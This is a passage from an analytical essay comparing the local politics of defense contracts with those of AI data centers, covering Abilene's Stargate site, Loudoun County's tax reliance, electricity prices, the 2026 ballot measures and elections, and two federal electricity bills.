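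This may be one reason older studies found so little. If a researcher credits Texas with money that workers in Ohio receive, Texas's stake looks too large and Ohio's too small. Random errors of this kind pull the estimated effect toward zero. Suppose every $10 million that stays in a district raises support by 4 points, but only half the recorded money stays. A study using the recorded amounts would find an effect of 2 points per $10 million. Some of the missing effect would be in other districts, where the study recorded no money.

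But subcontracts also do less for local economies than prime contracts do. Park and colleagues compared individual business sites and found that subcontract work raised employment by less than prime contract work did, even among sites of similar size in the same industry. They attribute the difference to less stable business relationships. A firm that may lose the order next year has reason to use overtime or spare capacity before it hires. In a revised version for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, they also estimated a much smaller local multiplier for subcontracts than for prime contracts.

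Supplier maps correctly show that money travels far from where the prime contractor is based. But counting districts exaggerates the political support, because a small, temporary order counts as much as a factory that has built the same aircraft for twenty years. A map can also count the same money twice if it credits the whole contract to the prime contractor's state and the subcontracts to the suppliers' states.

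In the earlier example of a $1 billion program, 108 districts could break even if people there felt a quarter of each contract dollar as a gain. If they felt only an eighth of each subcontract dollar, the break-even contract would double to $18.4 million, and the program could fund contracts of that size in only 54 districts. The one-eighth figure is an assumption, because Park and colleagues measured employment and output rather than what voters notice. But any reduction in the local gain makes it harder to build a majority from small orders.

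Thorpe's later data also suggest that subcontracts don't reach every district in useful amounts. The average district had five subcontracts, but half had no more than one, and the top tenth had at least 15. Districts in the "Gunbelt", the regions where the defense industry is concentrated, averaged 6.7 subcontracts, compared with 2.4 elsewhere. Prime contracts were even less widespread, since at least half of the districts had none. Subcontracting widens a program's support, but much of the extra work goes to regions that already have a defense industry.

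### Why the votes are hard to interpret

Districts and defense firms influence each other. A place with many veterans and conservative voters may elect a hawkish representative, welcome a weapons plant and support a larger military for reasons unrelated to the plant's payroll. *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (Bartels, 1991) examined public opinion as a separate possible influence on defense votes during President Reagan's defense buildup. If a study leaves out local opinion, its estimate of the effect of contracts may include the effect of opinion.

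Controlling for party and ideology creates the opposite risk, because contracts may have helped shape both. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, notes that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s, and that the parties had switched positions by the 1980s. Over those decades, defense money flowed disproportionately to the South and West, which became more Republican, while the Democrats' urban base in the Northeast and Midwest lost part of its share. If defense jobs helped make Republicans the more hawkish party, a study that compares members only within each party will miss that influence. The Vietnam War and the realignment of the South over civil rights could also have changed the parties' positions, so we can't attribute the whole shift to contracts.

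Ideology scores have a related weakness because researchers usually calculate them from roll-call votes, some of which may be about defense. A member who votes for weapons because of local jobs will then look more conservative, and part of the effect of those jobs will appear in the results as an effect of ideology.

Close votes are also rare. Of the 34 votes Thorpe used, only three had margins of fewer than 20.

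| Vote on a proposed cut | For the cut | Against | Members who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 parts, 1995 | 203 | 219 | 9 |
| B-2 parts, 1997 | 209 | 216 | 4 |
| F-22 research, 1995 | 126 | 293 | 84 |
| F-22 research, 1996 | 119 | 307 | 95 |
| All defense programs by 5 percent, 1997 | 89 | 332 | 122 |

An effect too small for a study to detect could still have decided either of the B-2 votes, though it would have made no difference to the F-22. An effect that is small on average can therefore still be decisive occasionally. But the extra B-2 bombers were never built, even though their supporters won on the House floor.

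The votes Congress holds are not a random sample of its decisions. Sponsors may withdraw a program that is certain to lose, and opponents may not force a vote on one with overwhelming support. If contracts created that support, the voting record won't show their influence. A vote on a program that is sure to pass can also hide this influence, because members whose votes aren't needed can publicly oppose the program without endangering jobs at home.

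Much of the bargaining happens in committees before the full House or Senate votes. A chairman can add money to a bill in committee, as Jamie Whitten was able to do for the Yellow Creek rocket plant, and other members may then accept the whole bill for unrelated reasons. About 15 percent of the members in Thorpe's data sat on a defense committee. Including committee membership in the equation accounts for how those members vote on the floor but not for what they put in the bill. Lindsay's *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* is broader. It covers the behavior of both committees and the full chambers, and includes case studies of the Trident submarine and three missile programs.

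None of these studies looks separately at votes held after fatal accidents. That would require comparable votes on the same program shortly before and after a crash, and data on each member's local stake at the time. Researchers could then check whether members with little local contract work turned against the program more often than members of the same party with more. Congress rarely holds such pairs of votes, and it held none around the Osprey crash of 1992.

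## Who gains and who pays where data centers are built

Thorpe measured how much districts rely on defense facilities, which depend on money from Congress. AI companies and their investors pay for data centers, so a district's stake in one comes from construction work, permanent jobs and local taxes. Building a large data center takes thousands of workers for two or three years, but running it takes far fewer. The area's main lasting gain is tax revenue, and local governments often give up much of it to attract the project.

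### Where the data centers are

The government has no database of data centers, so counts come from private trackers. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, used one called Data Center Map. They found more than 3,000 data centers operating in February 2026 and more than 1,500 on the way, including sites where a developer had only secured the land.

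| State | Operating | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 398 | 287 |
| Texas | 296 | 170 |
| California | 277 | 54 |
| Ohio | 166 | 57 |
| New York | 148 | 6 |
| Illinois | 139 | 123 |
| Arizona | 98 | 86 |
| Georgia | 94 | 141 |
| Indiana | 38 | 54 |

Urban areas have 87 percent of operating data centers, but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas, and 39 percent are in counties that have none yet.

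Another tracker, Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), gives quite different totals, with 1,419 data centers operating, 571 under construction and 2,602 planned in early November. Cleanview counts buildings and concentrates on large sites, while some directories count several rooms in one building as separate data centers. Construction Dive (2026) used Cleanview's data to report that planned and operating projects nearly tripled between March and August. Some of that growth may come from a change in counting, because Cleanview listed 1,897 data centers in June and now lists 4,592 buildings on 1,532 campuses.

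The best available count by congressional district covers only future projects. Allen and Baustin (2026), in *What Most Battleground House Districts Have In Common*, reported for Politico that companies were planning or building about 1,500 data centers in 232 districts, split almost evenly between the parties. That is more than the 218 districts needed for a House majority but far fewer than the 383 on Northrop's list for the B-2. Like a supplier map, the count ignores size, so a small server building counts as much as a thousand-acre campus. Many of the planned sites may never open. In June, their combined power capacity was more than ten times that of all the data centers Cleanview listed as operating.

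### Abilene, Texas

Abilene, a West Texas city of about 126,000 people, has the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centers across the country. A company called Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), work began in May 2024, the first of eight buildings opened in September 2025, and the last two were probably running by November 2026.

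The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency, put the investment at $47 billion in *Project Radiance* (2025). Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $31.2 billion. Construction employed more than 1,000 people in January 2025, more than 6,400 that September and about 9,000 at the latest count. Some of that work will continue, because a developer has registered a ninth building on the site, which will cost $6.3 billion and is due to be completed in April 2027.

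Estimates of permanent jobs vary widely. The lowest, 57, appeared in early reports and was a guaranteed minimum, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The development agency expected 400, or at least 50 per building. Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700, including jobs at a nearby expansion that OpenAI later abandoned. By August 2026 Oracle's figure was 1,000, according to KTTZ's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026).

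The city waived 85 percent of its property tax on the eight buildings. The agency still expects them to bring the city $22.6 million a year for 20 years, equal to 32 percent of its budgeted property tax revenue, and the county $18.0 million. The school district stands to receive much more because the study behind these forecasts assumed that it would not waive any of its taxes. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) estimates the district's direct gain at $163 million a year, more than twice the property tax the district collected in 2024. The district may not keep all of that because Texas reduces state aid to school districts as their taxable property grows.

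These forecasts also depend on how appraisers value the buildings and equipment. In its *State of the Appraisal*, the Central Appraisal District of Taylor County valued the unfinished site at $419 million for 2025. It took 8 percent off the value of the mechanical and electrical equipment for the first year's wear. Unless the owners keep replacing equipment, its taxable value will fall.

Residents are already paying higher rents. The average rent in Abilene reached almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, about $850, or nearly 50 percent, more than a year earlier. By comparison, the city's expected tax revenue comes to about $180 a year for each resident. Tenants with older leases may have escaped much of the increase, and landlords gained from it. The city was short of housing before the project began, but in June Abilene Christian University said that more than 100 of its incoming students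 had nowhere to live. A case manager at a homeless shelter told KUT News that finding a family a home could now take six months instead of just over one.

A local brewery reported more customers, while employees at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen saw no difference. In an interview that Oracle published, *‘Mid-Sized and Mighty’* (2026), the head of the development agency said that hotels were full and that a friend with a small taxi service had rented six more cars. Much of this business depends on construction workers and should shrink when they leave. Rents should also ease then, and the tax revenue will continue, so the worst of the hardship comes before most of the lasting benefit.

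The site's computers can draw 824 megawatts, and the appraisal district puts the whole site's capacity at 1,200 megawatts, enough for about a million households. The developer's plans included an on-site gas plant of up to 360.5 megawatts, according to The Dallas Express. The Texas Observer opinion article *In Abilene, Stargate Project Puts AI Boom Ahead of Human Health* objected that the plant's permit allows 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and that some homes and other buildings are within half a mile.

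Water use looks much smaller. Oracle expects each building to need 12,625 gallons a year to maintain its cooling system, so all eight together would use about as much as one average household. That excludes the water needed to first fill the system, which R&D World put at around a million gallons, and any water that power stations elsewhere use to generate the site's electricity.

### Jobs per billion dollars

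The 1987 study of NASA's contracts estimated 209,000 jobs from $8.6 billion of spending. Consumer prices are now about 2.9 times what they were then, so that is roughly 8,400 jobs per billion of today's dollars. Abilene's 400 permanent jobs for $47 billion come to about nine per billion.

| | Spending in today's dollars | Jobs | Per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA contracts, fiscal 1987, including suppliers | $25 billion | 209,000 for one year | 8,400 |
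| Abilene, permanent jobs on site | $47 billion | 400 | 9 |
| Abilene, permanent jobs including local suppliers and shops | $47 billion | 2,354 | 50 |
| Abilene, construction plus 20 years of operation | $47 billion | 78,130 job-years | 1,700 |

The first two rows exaggerate the difference. NASA had to spend another year's budget to keep its jobs for another year. Abilene's permanent jobs continue after the owners have paid for the buildings, although running the site also costs money. The NASA figure also includes jobs at suppliers across the country, while Abilene's 400 are only the people who work at the site.

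Job-years, each equal to one person working for one year, make a fairer comparison. The Perryman Group estimated 31,050 job-years of construction in and around Abilene and 2,354 continuing jobs, both including jobs at local suppliers and shops. If the continuing jobs last 20 years, the total is 78,130 job-years, or about 1,700 per billion dollars, a fifth of the NASA figure.

Even that comparison is rough. The Perryman Group counted jobs only in the Abilene area, so it left out work in American factories that made equipment for the site. But the $47 billion excludes 20 years of operating costs, which makes the result look better for Abilene. Both studies used input-output models, and neither shows how many of the workers would otherwise have been unemployed.

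A member of Congress probably cares more about the number of direct jobs in the district than about any of these ratios. Avco's subcontract for the B-1's wings gave its Nashville employees a reason to support the bomber. A data center brings in thousands of temporary workers, many from elsewhere, and then employs a few hundred people permanently, who have a similar reason to support it.

### Counties that rely on the taxes

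Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, D.C., is the clearest example of a place that depends on data centers. Buddy Rizer, who runs the county's economic development office, reported in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025) that data centers provided 38 percent of its general fund revenue from less than 3 percent of its land. The county expects $1.2 billion from them this year, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. It has used the money to build 32 schools and has cut the property tax rate by 48 cents per $100 of value over 13 years, which saves the owner of a $500,000 house $2,400 a year.

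Much of this revenue comes from the computers, which Loudoun taxes at $4.15 per $100 of value, about five times its rate on land and buildings. This revenue can fall, because computers lose value quickly and companies can delay replacing them. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reported that the county set up a fund in 2023 to protect itself against swings in data center revenue. *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary of the latest budget by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, says that data centers provide 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of the increase. The group expects the building boom to end, so it wants the county to stop becoming more dependent on data centers.

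Other places gain on a smaller scale. Prince William County, next to Loudoun, projected $549.7 million from data centers for fiscal 2027, about 28 percent of its general fund tax revenue, according to Potomac Local (2026). Denton, Texas, proposed cutting its property tax rate by 7.88 percent, partly because of what its staff called a "short-term boost" in taxable equipment. The cut would save the owner of an average home about $203 a year, according to KERA News' *Denton starts planning out $2.22B budget* (2026).

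Struggling towns may want a data center even more. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) describes a rural community in Georgia that lost its biggest employer and 70 percent of its tax base and is now trying to attract a data center. The mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, worries about what will happen to the local high school and roads without new development. These towns could come to rely on a data center as heavily as some districts rely on a weapons plant.

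Reliance on taxes differs politically from reliance on jobs because the people who benefit from the taxes may not know it. A laid-off machinist knows what he has lost, but a homeowner may not know that a data center paid for part of the local school, or may credit the county supervisors for the lower tax rate. The supervisors know where the money comes from, but they don't vote in Congress.

### The dispute over tax breaks

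Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. The exemption comes to roughly $230 per Virginian, while the $1.2 billion in local revenue comes to about $2,700 per Loudoun resident. When Rizer defended the industry, state senator Creigh Deeds replied that this was what you would expect someone from Loudoun County to say.

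The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* supports ending the state exemption, even though this looks like a standard case of distributive politics, in which a county that benefits from a policy would be expected to defend it. One possible reason is that the county would keep taxing its existing data centers even if the state ended the exemption. The party's members may also care more about state spending on schools and health care than about the county's next data center.

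The Data Center Coalition, the industry's association, argues that restrictions would deprive communities of tax revenue and of payments from technology companies. Loudoun's budget readily supports that claim. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), the coalition's representative Dan Diorio also said that data centers encourage investment in American manufacturing. The manufacturing argument could matter more in Congress, since it would give districts without data centers a reason to support them.

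One of the critics, Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies to companies, calculates that the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption is approaching $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Texas would have collected that money only if the companies had built there without the exemption. The coalition's figures have the opposite weakness, because they count all the revenue as a gain even if the company would have come anyway and paid more.

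Abilene shows how much depends on that question. The Perryman Group's forecast of $18.6 million a year in direct city taxes is what remains after the 85 percent abatement, so the full tax would be about $124 million. Let p be the chance that the company would have gone elsewhere without the abatement. Offering it brings in more city tax on average only if

18.6 > (1 − p) × 124,

that is, if p is above 85 percent. The required chance falls to about 37 percent if the city also counts the $163 million in school taxes, which it would lose along with the project, though the state might take back some of that gain. Robert Hanna, then the city manager, defended the abatement by saying that Abilene had to fight for everything good that came its way. He may have been right, but only the company knew what it would have done without the offer.

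### Electricity bills

A utility's customers pay for power plants and wires as well as fuel, and the plants and wires cost about the same however much electricity people use. Suppose they cost $1 billion a year and the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for them. If a data center adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand and the utility has the spare capacity to supply it, that part of the price falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on plants and lines, it rises to 10.8 cents. Spending another $200 million a year would leave the price unchanged, provided that everyone pays the same rate and the extra demand does not make fuel or wholesale power more expensive.

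Until 2024, the first effect seems to have been stronger in most places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where electricity use grew most, according to the American Public Power Association. Companies may have built data centers where power was cheap, which could explain the result. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, tried to correct for this in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) and still found that data centers modestly lowered average prices between 2015 and 2024.

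Other evidence points to increases. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in a sample of counties after their first data center arrived. The review also notes that the Berkeley result does not hold in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. PJM pays power plants to be available, at prices set by auction, and E3 attributed part of a recent change in those prices to growing demand, mainly from data centers.

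National averages up to 2024 may also be a poor guide to future prices. Retail electricity prices rose 2.5 percent faster than inflation in 2025, and Storrow (2026) suggests in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that demand may have begun to outgrow some regional grids. Ryan Wiser, one of the Berkeley researchers, said "It could go either way" in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025).

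Even a small increase in electricity bills could cause political trouble. A $1 billion weapons program costs each U.S. resident about $3 in taxes, too little for most people to notice. An electricity bill arrives every month, and customers may blame a data center when it rises, even if fuel or storm repairs caused the increase. Higher wholesale prices also spread across a region, so data centers can raise bills in districts that get no tax revenue from them.

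Seets and Radde found in survey data that Americans who live within five miles of an existing or planned data center have much the same views as other Americans about how data centers affect jobs, energy costs and the environment. Most existing data centers are in cities, where neighbors may barely notice them, so opinion could differ in a small town that relies on one.

### Private money and public permission

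Members of Congress who defended the F-22 had to win a vote to keep production going, and they lost, whereas supporters of a data center need no such vote. In Texas's state records, the entry for Abilene's ninth building describes the project as "privately funded, on private land for private use". J.P. Morgan expected the largest technology companies to invest $697 billion in data centers in 2026, according to Construction Dive. That spending continues until the companies or their investors change their minds or a government stops them.

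In Congress this favors the industry. A bill to restrict data centers has to pass the House and the Senate and then be signed by the president or survive a veto, and its opponents can block it at any of these steps. In the Senate, 41 members can usually do so by refusing to end debate. By contrast, the defenders of a government program have to get Congress to fund it every year, or the program stops.

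But states, counties and utilities make most decisions about data centers. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) describes state and local governments struggling with how to regulate the centers. A single project may need several approvals.

| What the project needs | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|
| Permission to use the land | City or county officials, or voters through a change to the city charter |
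| A local tax break or bond | City council or county commission |
| A state tax exemption | State legislature |
| A power connection and an electricity rate | Utility and state utility commission |
| A permit for a gas plant on the site | State environmental regulator |

A company can sometimes overcome a local refusal by paying more tax or generating its own power, as Oracle and its partners plan to do in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. A ban on building is harder to overcome. Epoch AI lists local opposition as a real obstacle to Stargate and cites Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned future data centers.

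This division of power also lets members of Congress stay out of the argument. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, has six operating and six planned data centers in his district. "People should not want their member of Congress deciding local zoning decisions," he said in Politico's *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026). A member who voted for the space shuttle could take credit for the jobs it brought to the district. Barrett did not approve these data centers, so he can claim less credit and has less reason to defend them.

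As a rough calculation, suppose a government program has a 95 percent chance of winning each yearly vote in Congress, and the votes are independent. Its chance of surviving 15 of them is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent, and if it loses, an agency like NASA has no other legislature to ask. A data center that needs five local approvals, each with the same odds, has a 77 percent chance of getting them all. If it fails, the company can try another town, which raises its chance of succeeding in at least one of the two places to 95 percent.

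Local opposition can therefore block many sites without slowing the industry much, as long as other towns are willing to host data centers. A statewide moratorium is a greater threat because it blocks every new site in the state at once. Data centers are also hard to move, so states can raise their costs after they open. In June 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed a fee on data centers' diesel generators that would raise $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, about as much as Loudoun County expects from data centers this year.

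## Data centers in the 2026 elections and in Congress

Data centers bring their host communities tax revenue and some permanent jobs, which could give voters there a reason to defend the industry. The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large test of whether voters would do so. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry on almost all of them. Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers, elected governors who had campaigned against the building boom. A month later, the outgoing Congress passed a law that makes data centers pay more for electricity and also speeds up the energy projects they need.

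### Polls, advertisements and promises

In NBC News' exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 76 percent would oppose a new one in their own community.

The issue still came last of the five in the poll. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) gives a figure of 56 percent for data centers and AI combined, compared with 90 percent for government corruption and 89 percent for the cost of living. Voters could evidently call several issues important, so the 56 percent includes many people who cared more about something else. Trish (2026) notes in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that about two thirds of that group were Democrats. Most of them would probably have voted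 for their party anyway.

Opposition to having a data center nearby is less partisan. University of Massachusetts researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found 65 percent opposed, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. When asked to explain, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Seets and Radde found that living near a data center makes little difference, so the benefits don't seem to have persuaded nearby residents.

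Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. The total had been about $45 million in early September, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), so campaigns probably spent most of the money in the last two months. Strategists evidently expected the issue to win votes, but the spending doesn't show whether it did.

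Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, found that of the 34 winning candidates for governor it examined, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, ABC News reported. The first group is broad, since a rule requiring companies to disclose their water use would count. Wisconsin's new governor, David Crowley, is one of the Democrats who moved furthest. He opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for that position, and later supported one.

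### The local ballot measures

Published totals for the ballot measures range from 33 to 46 wins for limits on data centers, mainly because of what each source counted and when. The most complete count is from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports wins for limits in 40 of the 41 contests on 3 November and in all six held earlier in the year, or 46 of 47 in total. Three more contests are due in December. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) uses the whole-year figures. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives "at least 33" of 41 because some results were still missing. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, give 44 of 47 but also say that all but one passed and that eight were still being counted.

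The 40 results include 13 contests in which voters defeated a measure that would have helped or endorsed data centers, so a "no" vote counted as a vote for limits.

| Result on 3 November | Contests |
|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 |
| Partial ban approved, for example on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium approved | 3 |
| Other binding limit approved | 5 |
| Binding measure in favor of data centers defeated | 6 |
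| Advisory vote against data centers | 9 |
| Proposed limit defeated | 1 |

Slade and colleagues counted only 265,967 votes, about a third of the population of one House district, and 77 percent of them favored restrictions. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many of the votes were in places where opponents had already organized. A town that was happy with its data center had little reason to hold a vote. That may explain why these towns voted, but it less easily explains why the average margin was 49 percentage points.

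Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people with a data center project already in progress, was the exception. Trish writes that local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would reduce revenue and hold back development. This fits Cohen and Noll's finding about projects already under way. But Harwood's measure was also one of the mildest on any ballot, since it would only have required a review of certain industrial projects, including data centers.

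Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, decided that any development costing more than $450 million at a former General Motors factory, where a data center is proposed, would need their approval. They did not trust the city to decide alone, though they didn't reject the data center itself. The site's history as a factory had made Janesville seem a likely place for the industry to find support.

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) advises developers that many of the new limits apply only to large sites, typically those using over 25 megawatts, or last only about 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Existing data centers may gain, because they'll face less new competition and can charge higher rents. A ban on new data centers therefore divides the industry, since it also hurts companies that need more computers, whereas ending production of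 the F-22 took work away from every company that supplied it. A county that already taxes many data centers keeps that revenue under a ban, so it has less to lose than a town that depends on a weapons plant.

### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promoted data centers as well as the F-35, and promised that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". But as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permitting system.

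Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause "in name only", promised a moratorium until the legislature passed protections, and won the election. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott might have done better if he had taken a tougher position earlier, but doubted that he would have won.

Abbott could praise the F-35 without upsetting many Texans because its suppliers take little from their neighbors, but data centers compete with other Texans for water and electricity. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986, said ranchers everywhere worried about their water, and he considered his promise to fight data centers critical to his victory. Large customers, mainly data centers, have asked for about 200 gigawatts of power in Texas, more than twice the state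 grid's record output. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, said there was "literally no way" to supply it. A moratorium would therefore block many projects that companies could not have built soon anyway.

In Ohio, Republican Senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown by 45.1 percent to 50 percent, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Husted had promoted Ohio to data center companies as lieutenant governor. Brown called him "the face of data centers" and blamed him for $2.5 billion in tax breaks. The Republican Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around his neck. Senator Bennett Johnston became the Super Collider's chief defender after Louisiana was promised a magnet factory, and nobody seems to have held the factory against him. Husted had helped bring Ohio far more investment than the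 factory would have brought Louisiana, but Brown campaigned against him for it.

Georgia's new governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause on data center construction. Democrats also won a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, and Ruddock notes that they will control it for the first time since 1996. That result may matter as much as the governor's race, because the commission can influence what data centers pay for power even if the legislature rejects a moratorium.

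Some members of Congress had tried to avoid the subject of data centers. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, had called them a local zoning matter. He lost to Will Lawrence, a Democrat who wants a moratorium.

### Box Elder County, Utah

The November results are hard to interpret because voters were also choosing between parties. Utah's Republican primaries in June avoid that problem. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of the state Senate, had championed Stratos, a proposed AI campus in Box Elder County that could use up to 9 gigawatts, more than seven times the planned capacity of the Abilene site. He lost to Stephanie Hollist, 43 percent to 34 percent, becoming the first sitting Senate president in modern Utah history to lose a primary. Two county commissioners who had backed Stratos also lost. The commissioners' defeats are better evidence about host communities because all their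 voters live in the county.

Residents feared that Stratos would strain the grid and use up scarce water near the Great Salt Lake. They may also have resented how the state approved it. Adams chaired the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that approved the early plans and can override county zoning.

Thiokol's booster plant is in the same county, near Brigham City. Utah senator Jake Garn was well placed to help the plant at the time of the Challenger accident, and his colleague Orrin Hatch was still a powerful defender of it 24 years later, when Congress wrote the 2010 NASA law. By contrast, the commissioners who supported Stratos lost their seats before the project was built.

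The rocket plant already had workers who could lose their jobs, while Stratos could only promise jobs. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because the towns around Yellow Creek, Mississippi, welcomed a rocket plant that was still only planned. Stratos also raised more fears about water and power than a rocket plant did. An operating data center threatened with closure would be a closer comparison, but none of the 2026 disputes was about closing one.

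### How much data centers moved votes

Democrats did well almost everywhere in November. NBC News projected that they would hold 258 House seats, and they gained at least 262 seats in state legislatures. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election a referendum on President Trump and the economy, and dismissed talk of a data center election as "wish-casting". The critics of data centers who won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia may have won mainly because they were Democrats.

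Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, 12 of any 15 would be boosters on average. Newsweek gave Republicans in Congress an average of 3.64 out of 5 for their support of data centers, so boosters were probably common among those who kept their seats too. Most incumbents who lose also come from competitive districts, so the losers should be compared with Republicans who won in similar districts.

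Counting the losers who had data centers in their districts would not settle the question either, because safe districts were almost as likely as competitive ones to have one planned or under construction. In June, Allen and Baustin found such projects in 40 of the 69 competitive House districts, or 58 percent. Their national total of 232 districts leaves 192 of the other 366, or 52 percent.

Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, studied election returns from 1,540 counties in 16 states. Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same state, and the pattern held in 14 of the 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). If the jobs and tax revenue had won voters over, these counties should have moved less toward Democrats than others, because the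 Republican president strongly supports data centers.

The group campaigns on AI and has an interest in this result. Data centers may also cluster in growing suburbs that were moving toward Democrats for other reasons. To address this, the group looked at counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points and where a data center was only proposed. After it adjusted for population, race, past votes and recent trends, the gap was 1.1 points. In strongly Republican counties with large data centers, Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1 percent, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. That suggests some Republicans stayed home rather than switching parties. The group cautions that these results don't prove data centers caused the change.

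Even if the effect is real, it's small. If every Ohio county had a large data center, and each moved 2.2 percent of its voters from Husted to Brown, the margin would change by 4.4 points, less than Brown's 4.9-point win. But this calculation leaves out any effect that was the same everywhere. Higher electricity bills can anger voters in counties without data centers, and a comparison between counties can't detect that.

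The industry has local supporters, especially among officials whose job is to attract business. Michigan Public reports that Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, heard about Meta's plan for a huge data center within 15 minutes of her appointment and welcomed it. She argues that rural areas with shrinking populations badly need such investment. Because she was appointed, she does not have to defend that view in an election, as the Box Elder commissioners had to.

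### The electricity bills in Congress

Both parties wanted to vote on electricity prices before the election. In September the House passed Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. Under the bill, state regulators would have had to consider charging very large power users for the grid upgrades they need, but could have declined to do so. On 30 September the bill got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to advance, according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

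Democrats blocked the bill because they wanted a mandatory rule. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "a fraud". Democrats also knew that passing it could help Husted win reelection. The bill could therefore fail without anyone defending the data center companies.

The House vote shows how little protection the industry got from members whose districts were about to host it. All but 18 of the 435 House seats produced a vote for the bill, so members from at least 214 of the 232 districts with data centers on the way must have supported it. But it was an easy vote, because the bill didn't force any company to pay anything. Members could take a position without giving anything up, as they could with the 1986 letter against Thiokol's booster monopoly.

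The second bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, was much stronger. Two Republican and two Democratic senators negotiated it before the election. The Senate passed it on 19 November and the House on 1 December. CBS News reported in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* that Trump signed it on 3 December.

| | Ratepayer Protection Act | Affordability and Jobs Act |
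|---|---|---|
| Users covered | 100 megawatts or more | New data centers of 20 megawatts or more |
| Duty to pay for upgrades | States could decline | Mandatory |
| House vote | 417 to 3 | 249 to 176 |
| Senate vote | 57 to 43, short of 60 | 62 to 33 |
| Outcome | Blocked | Law |

The new law makes data centers pay the full added cost of the power plants and lines that serve them. It also limits major environmental reviews to two years and gives opponents 150 days, instead of six years, to challenge most federal permits in court. The faster process covers power lines, pipelines and power plants of all kinds, so data centers could get electricity sooner.

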